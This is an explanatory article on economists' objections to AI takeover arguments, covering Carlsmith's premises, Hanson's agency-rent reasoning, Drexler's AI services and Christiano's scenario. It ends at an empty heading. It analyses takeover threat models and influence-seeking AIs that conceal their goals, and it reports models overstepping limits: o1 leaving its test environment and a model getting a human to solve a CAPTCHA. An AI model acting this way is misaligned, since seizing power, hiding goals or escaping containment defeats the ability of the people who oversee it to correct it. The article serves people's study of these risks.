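# Economic objections to AI takeover scenarios and the assumptions about agency they dispute

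## The takeover argument and the premises economists dispute

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world's resources and decisions against the will of humans, by force, fraud or stealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for taking it seriously in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and others who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) have refined his case since. Most of these researchers come from philosophy and computer science. A smaller group of economists, and writers who borrow from economics, think they have neglected questions that economics has studied for decades, such as how employers deal with staff who have interests of their own and why armed rivals usually settle. These critics argue that trade, law, competition or the AI's own interest would make a takeover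 impossible or unprofitable.

Their objections have different targets, so it helps to have the takeover argument in separate steps first.

### The argument in five premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is one of the most careful statements of the takeover argument. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used six premises about the years up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The version below keeps most of his reasoning but regroups it to separate out the steps economists dispute.

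1. Firms will build goal-directed agents, meaning systems that choose actions because those actions bring about outcomes the systems favour.
2. Some of these agents will be misaligned: their goals will differ from those their makers or users intended.
3. Most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and power.
4. One AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, will become able to overpower humanity.
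5. That AI or group will then gain more by taking what humans have than by trading for it.

If premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 hold, some AI will try to take over. If premise 4 holds as well, it will succeed.

The main argument for premise 1 is that goal-directed systems are useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a campaign all involve using a model of the world to choose actions that lead to a desired result, and Carlsmith expects that an AI unable to do this would be of limited use. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, adds that an owner who had to specify what the system should do in every circumstance would lose much of the benefit of having it, so owners will prefer to give it a goal and let the system work out how to achieve it.

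Misalignment, in premise 2, is narrower than malfunction. If an AI trading shares loses money because it misjudged a price, the fault lies in its competence, not its goal. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. Some misalignment does not threaten human control. Carlsmith also describes an AI that runs an electrical grid meant to serve two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the AI has not tried to keep control of the grid or acquire anything else.

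Premise 3, usually called instrumental convergence, holds that most final goals give an agent reason to seek resources, power and its own survival. The takeover argument uses it to explain why an AI with a flawed goal would compete for power.

The standard term for premise 4 is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough power to defeat all opponents combined. In Bostrom's words, quoted in a 2025 essay by Carlsmith, the advantage must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An AI with such an advantage would probably be a superintelligence, far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, though the definition does not require that. Carlsmith's own argument requires only that power-seeking by AI systems add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, which many systems acting separately could bring about. His 2025 essay describes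 a broad class of "global vulnerability conditions", in which humans stay in charge only because AIs choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrict them keep working. A critic who shows that no single AI will outgrow all the others has therefore answered Bostrom's version more fully than Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith did not list premise 5 separately among his original six. He came to regard this as a gap, and in the 2025 essay he writes that people too often leave instrumental convergence vague, as he had done himself. Even if power would be useful to an AI, seizing it may not be better than the AI's best alternative, which economists would call the opportunity cost of the seizure.

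Each step is conditional on the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of the steps' probabilities. Five premises at 80 percent each give about 33 percent. Carlsmith's estimate for his six premises together was roughly 5 percent by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. A critic can therefore lower the total without refuting any premise, since halving confidence in one premise halves the total. The total excludes the risk that people might build a power-seeking AI on purpose, which has to be added separately. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, labels each of Carlsmith's premises and points out that the argument can be challenged in many places, from whether the technology is feasible to whether anyone will have the money or political backing to build it.

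### Two meanings of "agent"

Economists and AI researchers use the word "agent" differently. In economics, an agent is someone who carries out a task for someone else, the principal. In the takeover argument, an agent is anything that pursues goals. Carlsmith describes the relevant ability as making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. On his account, the Go-playing program AlphaGo has this ability but a thermostat does not.

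An example from Thompson helps separate the two senses of "agent". A lawyer's car makes an odd noise, and he asks a mechanic to fix it without telling her how. Only the mechanic is an agent in the economist's sense, with the lawyer as her principal, but both are agents in the goal-directed sense because they act to bring about results they want. A burglar who broke into the garage that night would also be a goal-directed agent, perhaps a capable one, but not an agent in the economist's sense, because nobody delegated anything to him.

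Economic models of delegation fit the mechanic well. She knows more about engines than the lawyer does, so she may pad the bill or recommend a repair the car does not need, and the models predict how much this will cost him. They generally assume that he can refuse to pay, go to another garage or sue. The burglar has no such relationship with the lawyer. Economists and existential-risk researchers disagree partly about whether a misaligned AI would resemble a mechanic who overcharges or one who has begun to behave like the burglar.

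### Seizure and lawful displacement

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes a takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. The seizure need not be violent. Carlsmith worries about forms of power-seeking that include an AI copying itself to other machines, impersonating people, manipulating politics and making humans more dependent on it. An AI that gains control of a company by forging its board's signatures has seized it without hurting anyone.

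An AI that earns money and buys a company's shares at the market price has still gained power, which for Bales includes anything, such as money, that serves a wide range of goals. Whether humans lose power when AI systems gain it is, for him, a separate question. They might lose it lawfully and without any AI being misaligned. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, that humans could lose control through economic obsolescence, political marginalisation and a culture increasingly shaped by machines, even if every AI did exactly as its owner told it.

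The argument that AI systems will obey the law counters only the prediction of a seizure of power. Some economists who make it expect humans to end up with a small share of the world's power, and consider this acceptable so long as people keep their property and legal rights.

### Ability and incentive

An objection can concern the AI's ability to take over (premise 4) or its incentive to do so (premises 3 and 5). Premises 1 and 2 come earlier because they concern which kinds of system will exist.

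Carlsmith offers a simple way to think about the incentive. He compares the AI's best "rogue" option, in which it tries to gain power its makers never meant it to have, with its best option that stays within bounds. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at $S$, a failed attempt at $F$ and its best law-abiding course at $N$. Let $p$ be its chance of success, and let $C$ stand for the cost of the attempt, including any aversion it has to what it would need to do along the way. An attempt is then worthwhile, by the AI's own standards, when

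$$pS + (1-p)F - C > N.$$

As an invented example, suppose $S$ is 100, $F$ is 0 and $C$ is 5. The AI needs a chance of success above 65 percent if the law-abiding course is worth 60, and above 95 percent if it is worth 90. If that course is worth 96, no chance is high enough, because even certain success yields only 95.

Someone who says that an AI *could not* take over is claiming that $p$ is small. This claim is attractive because it does not depend on what the AI wants, so it covers even a system that a malicious group built to seek power. But $p$ depends on the balance of power between the AI and everyone else, and that balance can shift as capabilities grow, as AI systems learn to work together, or as people give them control of more of the world's infrastructure. A small $p$ also deters an AI less when it has little to lose. If it believes its makers are about to shut it down, $N$ may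 be close to zero, and with the numbers above a 6 percent chance would be enough. Even a failed attempt could kill many people.

The claim that an AI *would not want to* take over means that $N$ is large compared with $S - C$. If the margin is wide enough, it protects humans even from an AI that would certainly win. But the margin can disappear without any change in the AI's power, for example if human labour loses its value to the AI or the AI becomes less patient. The claim must also hold for every AI able to take over, since a single exception could do so. And it assumes that the AI weighs its options sensibly. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes this assumption explicit, treating takeover as a rational choice by an AI that sees a realistic chance of success and judges its chances fairly well. An AI that misjudged its chances might attack even when doing so was against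 its interests.

The two kinds of objection are not fully independent, because the incentive objection is harder to defend without the ability objection. Carlsmith remarks that few people find it worth their while to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. They want the same thing in both cases, but the company takes far more effort. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage is like the person crossing the street. Its risk of failure has nearly vanished, and, as Carlsmith notes, an AI with many routes to power can probably find one that its scruples permit. The inequality then depends mostly on whether $S$ exceeds $N$, and he thinks even a weak form of instrumental convergence could tip that comparison towards takeover.

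### Who disputes which premise

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, mainly disputes premise 4. He expects AI to advance through many improvements spread across many firms, so that no one system gets far ahead of the rest of the world. He also doubts that misalignment (premise 2) would be as harmful as the takeover argument requires, because in the economics of delegation an agent with its own interests usually extracts some extra pay rather than taking over the firm.

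Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions the step from premise 3 to an actual grab for power. His objection is about the AI's incentives, but it depends on a limit to the AI's ability. According to Thompson, Gans argued in 2018 that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might not try to seize all resources, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs and might not be able to control them.

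Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI and used to work at the research organisation Epoch AI, rejects premises 4 and 5. He finds it unlikely that one AI could overpower a world full of competing AIs of similar strength. Even if it could, he argues, fighting is wasteful and risky, and the AI would probably do better by getting rich under a system of law and trade.

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, concedes the most. He assumes a misaligned superintelligence that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare, and in his harsher cases he also assumes that humans cannot punish it. He disputes premise 5 and concludes that the very worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

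Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a legal scholar, use game theory and bargaining models of war much as the economists do, but reach gloomier conclusions. They argue that as long as AI systems cannot legally own property or enforce contracts, humans and capable AI systems each have reason to strike first. They also argue that trade could help keep the peace if legislators granted AI systems those rights.

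## Tools, agents and the demand for autonomous AI

The takeover argument starts from the expectation that firms will build goal-directed agents because such systems are useful. Economic critics reply that firms buy AI to do a job, and that few jobs require a system with wide-ranging aims of its own. If a product did begin to pursue such aims, they argue, its owner would lose money and have good reason to notice and replace it.

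*Agenty AGI* (2022), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, treats software as more agent-like when its goals cover more domains and longer stretches of time. By this measure, a program told to maximise a family's wealth over the next century is more agent-like than one that books a flight. Premise 1 supports the takeover argument mainly if the market produces systems like the wealth-maximiser, since a system with a short-term goal has little use for the world's resources once that goal expires.

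### Owners who test what they sell

Hanson gave his version of the objection in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette. He argues that large organisations supply most AI, and that they test and monitor it in detail because doing so is cheap and because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment it causes. Many of these organisations compete, so a customer who dislikes how one firm's AI behaves can switch to another's. In his view, law and competition therefore push each supplier towards AIs that act lawfully and give customers what they want.

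Hanson infers from this that makers and customers will roughly choose the values implicit in an AI's actions. Everyday behaviour reveals those values, and a firm can test whether they hold in unusual situations. Hanson grants that an AI might act strangely in untested circumstances, or deceive people when it could get away with it. Humans do this too, he says, which is why organisations test for deception and watch more closely when conditions change fast.

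Some mistakes will still get through, and Hanson expects the organisations responsible and their customers to bear most of the harm. The worst failures he considers resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from a firm's owners. These hurt the people involved but usually not the rest of the world. Where a failure could hurt outsiders more than the firm that caused it, he would extend liability law and perhaps require the firm to carry adequate insurance.

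Hanson also applies this reasoning to the fear that an AI might improve itself very quickly and turn into an agent with radically different goals. He puts the probability of that whole scenario at much less than 1 percent. This estimate depends on several assumptions, including some about the speed of technical progress, so it is not his estimate for a change of goals alone. But he doubts that capable AIs naturally become agents, and he thinks it quite unlikely that owners who heavily monitor a very profitable system would miss a radical change in its values.

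Owners will clearly want to monitor their AI systems, but they may not be able to detect problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that developers do not know what their models can do before or during training, or for some time afterwards. Thompson describes a related difficulty, which AI researchers call the inner alignment problem. Even if a designer specifies the right goal, the system may learn to pursue something else that happened to score well in training. The system's goal does not drift in this case, because the wrong goal is already in place when the system passes its tests. The system acts on that goal after release, and an advanced system might have reason to hide it until then, so an owner watching for a change in behaviour would see none until it was too late.

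Readers also disputed the claim that makers can roughly choose an AI's values. In the comments on *What Are Reasonable AI Fears? by Robin Hanson, 2023*, a LessWrong post linking to the essay, one reader called this the crux of the disagreement and thought current technology could not do it. Another pointed out that GPT-4 behaved far better than the raw model reportedly had before OpenAI trained it on human feedback, and thought it unlikely that the good behaviour was all deception. Both could be right, because training can greatly change behaviour in situations similar to those it covers, but Hanson's argument also depends on that behaviour holding when an AI has a real opportunity to seize power, and no firm can safely create such an opportunity as a test.

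The incentive to monitor is also weaker for the largest harms than for ordinary ones. A firm can lose no more than its total assets, so it has no financial reason to take more care to prevent an accident that would ruin a continent than one that would only bankrupt the firm. Compulsory insurance would help because the insurer would charge for the risk in advance, but insurers can also go bankrupt.

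### Drexler's AI services

While Hanson's argument is mostly about suppliers, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, asked what buyers would want. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI would take the form of "comprehensive AI services". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service in his sense as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would end once it had translated the text it was given. Improving it would concentrate its computation on translating.

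He argues that people value AI systems for what they do, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Customers do need new services as their wants change, but developing a service is itself a job that AI can increasingly do. A laboratory that could build a general-purpose, self-improving agent could use the same technology to produce the agent's services as separate products, which it could test and replace one at a time. On his account, the agent would add little that anyone would pay for, and it would be harder to control.

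Drexler thinks this holds even for very large tasks, such as curing cancer. AI safety researchers have worried that a single agent given that goal might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler answers that biomedical research involves many different jobs, from modelling cells to deciding which projects get money. Different systems could do these jobs, and the law already requires human oversight of much of the work. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of it as a single task for one system to learn.

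He also doesn't expect competition to force people to hand over their most important decisions. He accepts that it will favour direct AI control where seconds matter, as in missile defence or financial trading. But strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from quickly. Leaders who gave up that choice would take on more risk for a shrinking benefit, so he expects them to keep it.

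Drexler concedes much to the other side. He thinks people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, partly because so many researchers want to build them. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that services linked together might begin to behave like an agent even if no one designed them to. He considers open-ended agents such as "money-maximizers" a particularly hard problem.

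That last concession weakens Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value. An investor who wants more money and does not much care how it is made might pay a great deal for an agent with that goal, whatever its effects on others. Drexler's case that the world *could* get the benefits of advanced AI without such agents is stronger than his case that nobody will buy them. He presents his model as partly a description and partly a recommendation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly combines the two, viewing AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of.

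### Why buyers pay for autonomy

The economics of delegation also provides a reply to Drexler. The lawyer in Thompson's example could tell the mechanic exactly how to repair his car only if he first found the fault himself, which is much of the work he wanted to pay her for. A buyer of AI is likewise paying partly for its freedom to choose how to do a task. That freedom can also lead to the behaviour that worries safety researchers. Thompson notes that an AI told to clean a factory will do better if it can accumulate supplies, and that owners may deliberately train systems to acquire resources where this makes them more productive.

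A buyer might try to keep the AI's intelligence while reserving all action to people. Holden Karnofsky, who later co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a proposal of this kind in the early 2010s, with Google Maps as his model: the software works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that the person becomes a bottleneck. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. If a person takes a share $h$ of the total time, and the AI's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

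$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}.$$

If human work takes up a fraction $h$ of the time a job requires, speeding up the rest by a factor of $k$ can never make the whole job more than $1/h$ times faster, however large $k$ becomes. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so speeding up the rest can never more than double the system's speed. The pressure to remove the human also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes ten minutes, one of which is human review. If the AI does its nine minutes of work a hundred times faster, the job takes about 65 seconds, and review takes up 92 percent of that time. A firm that hardly noticed the delay from review before would now have a strong reason to remove the reviewer.

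People may also come to add little to the quality of the result. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that humans contributed less as the programs improved, and that from around 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting human errors, even slips of the mouse. Users also check a system less when they trust it, so a human approver may provide little control.

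Gwern argues that agency makes an AI more intelligent as well as more useful, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, or how long to think about a problem, will learn more efficiently. This may well be true, but it uses a very broad idea of an agent, since choosing training examples does not require any aim beyond the task. The trading case has a similar limit, since a firm can remove people from individual trades while still restricting what its program may buy and how much it may risk.

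Others doubt that separate services could compete with a unified agent on performance. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into a competitive system. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, expected in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but that a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. He thought computer vision and language processing had already followed this pattern.

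### What companies sell, and what their models have done

The first part of Shah's forecast, which he shared with Drexler, has held up fairly well. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. Drexler still holds that structured workflows can steer very capable AI, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". But in his four-year update to *Reframing Superintelligence* he acknowledged that research groups still aspired to build unitary agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book predicting human extinction from AI, cites user demand as a reason AI companies are trying to make their systems more agent-like.

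The products on sale support parts of both accounts. Thompson cites two coding agents from 2025, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI reported that its staff gave Codex "repetitive, well-scoped tasks", which sounds like Drexler's services. Anthropic advertised Claude Code as able to work for several hours over thousands of steps, far too many for a person to approve one by one. Both products let the AI decide how to carry out a task, so they are weak evidence that buyers want systems with open-ended goals.

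Hanson expects owners to catch misbehaviour during testing. If Anyone Builds It gives two early examples of OpenAI models taking the initiative. The model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another model thought up a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Single incidents like these are not evidence of how often models overstep. The o1 case partly supports Hanson, because the model overstepped during a test, but it also counts against him, because the test environment did not contain the model.

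An automated system can act too fast for its owner to stop it, even when the owner is watching. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading went badly wrong. He argues that no profitable high-frequency trading firm can afford to put many people in the loop, so when a fault appears, those people may struggle to find it before the losses mount. Knight Capital's problem was a malfunction, not a change of goals, but the firm failed to stop it in time despite a strong financial incentive to do so.

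Neither of the OpenAI cases establishes that a model had a goal that outlasted its task. A model might leave its test environment because it is pursuing its assignment too hard, because it has misunderstood what it is allowed to do, or because it has a goal of its own. Thompson cites studies in which even rudimentary AI systems pursued power-seeking subgoals or showed an interest in them, but a subgoal may last no longer than the task it serves. Better evidence of a lasting goal would be a system that pursued the same unassigned aim across unrelated tasks, even when this made it worse at its assigned work. The two cases do give less reason to find bounded tasks reassuring, as Drexler does, since a system may overstep its limits while pursuing a limited goal.

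They also fit badly into Hanson's categories. His essay treats AIs partly as machines, which their owners can test and control, and partly as workers who might resent slavery and should have their freedom. Some systems may be neither. A government in a crisis might order a cyber agent to weaken a rival's ability to attack, with whatever restrictions officials can think of in time. The agent could obey every restriction and still cut the power to the rival's hospitals, because nobody told it not to. It would have no grievance that freedom or wages could settle, and it might act too fast for its owners to step in. Hanson could answer that this is ordinary bad delegation, which liability and experience will correct. That is plausible for a company that makes small mistakes often enough to learn from them, but a government that uses such an agent in a war may not get a second try.

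## Agency rents and what a cleverer agent costs its principal

Hanson had already applied the economics of delegation to AI in a 2019 reply to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The exchange that followed was largely about whether models of human employees and managers apply to AI at all.

### Christiano's scenario

In March 2019 Christiano posted *What failure looks like* on LessWrong. It describes a future in which firms and governments have already put AI to work throughout the economy, and humans lose control of it in two ways that may overlap. He thought the usual picture, in which one powerful AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong.

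The first has to do with measurement. Machine learning works well when a system can try many strategies and see which succeed. An AI could learn by experiment how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the kind of society Bob wants, because nobody can score the answer. Christiano therefore expects people to give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as reported crime in place of crime. As the systems get better at pursuing the stand-ins, the results match what people care about less and less. A police force run this way ends up suppressing complaints, and advisers end up persuading investors who want to change the world that they have done so. People correct the measures for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for humans and that job goes to AI as well. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something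 has gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a time.

The second way involves systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of policies (rules for choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. A policy of seeking influence would also score well, since doing a task well is a good way to be trusted with more. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such policies. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, and few goals match the intended one. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

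These AI systems would then be hard to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved rewards them for appearing that way. They would make themselves useful until humans relied on automation too heavily to recover if many systems failed together. At that point they would have more to gain from the aftermath of a collapse than from continued good behaviour. A war or a serious cyberattack could start such a collapse.

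Hanson doubts that one AI system will get far ahead of the rest of the world, but neither half of this story requires a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage. He therefore turned to the economics of delegation.

### Hanson's reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson interpreted Christiano's fear as one about agency rents. An agency rent is what an agent earns beyond the least it would accept, because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. A principal can also get less of what they wanted without the agent gaining anything, which Hanson calls agency failure. He took Christiano to predict that, as AI improved, both would grow enough to leave people far worse off.

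Hanson finds it more plausible that these losses grow in proportion to the activity. If people do twice as much through their agents and get twice the value, they also lose about twice as much to rents and failures, but they still come out ahead. A catastrophe requires the losses to outgrow the gains, and he knew of no support for that in the academic work on agency. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when more information is hidden, when results are a noisier guide to effort, when agents are hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents make it harder, all else equal. Their models typically assume that the agent reasons perfectly, yet the rents are usually modest.

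He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He wrote that it was far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable candidates, and he suspected the child would do better. He allowed that the relation between humans and AI might be special, but thought the burden of argument was on those who claimed it was.

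The condition "all else equal" matters because two items on Hanson's own list are hidden information and easy coordination, and a smarter agent may be better at both hiding and coordinating. Christiano has a similar worry about influence-seekers. He argues that any attempt to suppress them depends on knowing more than they do, an advantage that humans would lose as the systems improved. Intelligence could therefore be harmless in itself and still raise the cost of delegation, by an amount that depends on where it enters the model.

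### A worked example

Suppose a principal hires an agent for a project that either succeeds or fails. If the agent makes an effort, at a cost to itself of 3, the project succeeds with probability 0.8. If it idles, the probability is 0.5. The principal sees the result but not the effort. It can pay a bonus $b$ for success, but it cannot fine the agent for failure, and the agent's alternative is to earn nothing. The agent will make the effort only if

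$$0.8b - 3 \ge 0.5b,$$

so the bonus must be at least 10. The agent's expected pay is then 8, and after subtracting the cost of effort it keeps 5. That 5 is its rent. A principal who could see the effort would have paid 3 for it and kept the rest.

If success is worth 100 to the principal, paying the bonus makes sense. The principal expects $80 - 8 = 72$, compared with 50 from an idle agent and 77 if effort were visible. If success is worth only 20, the bonus costs more than it brings in, so the principal does better to pay nothing and let the agent idle. The principal then expects 10, compared with 13 if effort were visible. This loss of 3 is an agency failure with no rent, since the agent earns nothing.

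Monitoring reduces the rent. Suppose inspections catch an idle agent half the time, and an agent caught idling loses its bonus. Idling now pays only $0.25b$ on average, so a bonus of about 5.5 is enough, and the rent falls to about 1.4. If inspections never miss, the rent falls to zero.

Competition among agents is less reliable. A rival cannot win the job by offering to work for a bonus of 6, because the principal can work out that the rival, once hired, would expect 3 from idling and only 1.8 from making an effort. Competition would eliminate the rent if agents could pay for the job in advance, since they would bid up to 5 for it. Competition also helps if some agents have lower effort costs. An agent whose effort costs only 1.8 will make the effort for a bonus of 6, which lowers the rent to 3.

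That last agent might be the smarter one, in which case Hanson's twelve-year-old is right to prefer clever advisers. But suppose that greater intelligence raises the chance of success to 0.9 with effort and 0.7 without, while effort still costs 3. Effort now makes less difference to the result, so the principal has to raise the bonus to 15, and the rent more than doubles to 10.5. The principal still expects 76.5 from a project worth 100, more than the 72 it expected from the less capable agent. If the smarter agent is only better at fooling inspectors, it can at most raise the rent from 1.4 back to 5.

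These numbers fit Hanson's claim well. The rent varies and nothing resembling a catastrophe occurs, but that is because the agent has only two options, and the worse one is to idle.

### Advisers who deposed their rulers

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied to Hanson in May 2019 with *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Hanson's example reminded him of real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, who became Richard III. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Advisers have also overthrown many adult rulers.

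Armstrong thinks economists rarely see such cases because they study delegation where strong institutions punish egregious behaviour. Hanson's argument therefore relies on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI systems, and Armstrong would not count on that.

A commenter objected that a list of deposed kings leaves out the advisers who served loyally. On this view, a large gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser may do little extra harm unless children lost their thrones more often than adults did. Armstrong gave no rates for either group, so his examples cannot show that clever advisers are worse on average. They do show that an adviser's options can include taking the throne, a possibility missing from a model where the agent either works or idles. Another reader thought the average was the wrong measure, because one powerful AI that betrays its principal could be enough.

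Another comment under the post questions Hanson's main evidence, arguing that if economists assume every agent is perfectly rational, they never vary its intelligence and so cannot discover whether intelligence matters. Hanson could fairly answer that a perfectly rational agent is already as smart as an agent can be, and its rents are still modest. But such an agent is smart only at choosing from the options the economist has written down, while real intelligence also includes finding options that nobody listed.

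### A principal who has overlooked something

In February 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson took up that problem in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They searched the research on agency and consulted several economists. They considered both Christiano's scenario and Bostrom's, in which the makers of a single powerful AI give it a goal without realising that it can achieve that goal by doing something terrible.

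Adding a third action to the worked example shows this. The action costs the agent 1, guarantees success and does 1,000 of damage to the principal, who has never thought of it. With a bonus of 10, the agent gains 9 from this action and only 5 from honest effort, so it chooses the harmful one. The principal, who expected 72, ends up with $100 - 10 - 1{,}000 = -910$. Inspections for idleness do not help, because the agent is not idle. Without the bonus, the agent would have no reason to take the harmful action, which costs it 1.

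The agent's rent has risen only from 5 to 9. Carlier and Davidson describe scenarios of this kind as involving very high agency rents, but that is true only if "rent" means the principal's loss. If it means the agent's gain, the rent can be modest even when the outcome is disastrous.

Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist they consulted, agreed that such a model is easy to write. In his version, the principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and considers only carbon storage as a method, but the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also reduce it and would indirectly kill everyone. He suggested that economists give such cases little attention because the conclusion follows immediately. He also warned against concluding from agency research that such incentives cannot arise.

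Most agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. This assumption excludes the danger in Bostrom's scenario, so the modest rents in these models are not evidence that the danger is small. Adding an overlooked action to a model would not show how likely the danger is, because the economist has to decide whether the action exists. Carlier and Davidson give the example of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks simple terms in an AI's objective would rule out harmful behaviour. If he built a superintelligence on that principle, he could not use an agency model to find out whether he had missed something.

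Carlier and Davidson had two broader doubts about applying the research. First, after an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists who study unequal reasoning usually consider the opposite case, such as a firm that exploits an individual's mistakes. Hanson has maintained that some models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent and show no huge additional rents, but there seem to be few such models. Second, Carlier and Davidson doubted that results would generalize, because they depend heavily on the details of each model, as when a change in two probabilities doubled the rent above. They concluded that "How big are AI agency rents?" has no general answer.

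Hanson objected to much of this in the comments. He said he had never claimed that economists had strong evidence against large rents, only that those who thought AI radically different bore the burden of argument. He added that critics can call any theory's models limited and sensitive to their assumptions, and that they constantly say this about economics. On overlooked actions, he argued that real principals must often be unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have had every reason to model this unawareness if omitting it had made their models fail badly. In his view, those who think it matters for AI must say either that AI is a very different case or that modelling unawareness would be a real contribution to economics, in which case they should make that contribution.

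Carlier answered that the economists they had asked thought little could be learned from such models, because the conclusions follow so directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand, which is useful anyway. The authors conceded that Bostrom's scenario requires far greater unawareness than ordinary human cases do, and that this counts against the scenario. But they thought a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would fairly naturally produce that much unawareness.

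Hanson has a point about simple models, and the extended example shows how one can be useful. Suppose the principal suspects that the agent may have a ruinous option but cannot identify it. Offering the bonus raises the principal's expected result from 50 to 72 if there is no such option and lowers it from 50 to $-910$ if there is. The bonus is therefore worth offering if the probability of a ruinous option is below about 2 percent. If the principal bears only a tenth of the damage and strangers bear the rest, it will accept a probability of up to about 27 percent. Carlier and Davidson expect, in a footnote, that a principal in a war or under fierce competition might knowingly take a risk that leaves humanity worse off. They regard this as a problem of harm to third parties, which economists study separately from agency.

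An early version of the post stated that agents would inevitably extract some rents. Wei Dai, a reader, pointed to a standard model with conflicting interests and imperfect monitoring in which the agent gets no rent, and asked why competition would not eliminate rents. The corrected post says only that existing research is consistent with AI agents earning rents. In the worked example, the rent exists only because the principal cannot fine the agent or charge it for the job. Whether an AI could pay a fine depends on what it owns, so the correction leaves the size of AI rents open.

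### Whether people could stop delegating

Carlier and Davidson partly sided with Hanson on Armstrong's objection. Most agency models assume that courts enforce contracts, and the two agreed that this assumption fails if AI advances so fast that human institutions can no longer punish it. But they found enforcement plausible if AI systems are about as smart as humans, or if other powerful AIs do the enforcing. They added that people who could not enforce contracts with AI systems would promptly notice and stop using them.

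This last claim needs qualification. As one commenter noted, it assumes that people can learn by trial and error, which they cannot do if an AI behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. People might also notice small losses but carry on because the benefits were larger. Christiano described a further difficulty in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), where he imagined people delegating to 100 billion AI "employees" that would together be much more powerful than humans. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop them from reversing the change.

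Another reader thought Armstrong had taken the idea of a contract too literally. People delegate to software by programming it, so the closest thing to a contract with an AI is the set of motives its makers give it. The AI would have reason to preserve its own goals, so no court would be needed to enforce this contract. But it would be crucial to specify the motives correctly, and premise 2 of the takeover argument is that the makers will get some of them wrong.

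### What agents do with their earnings

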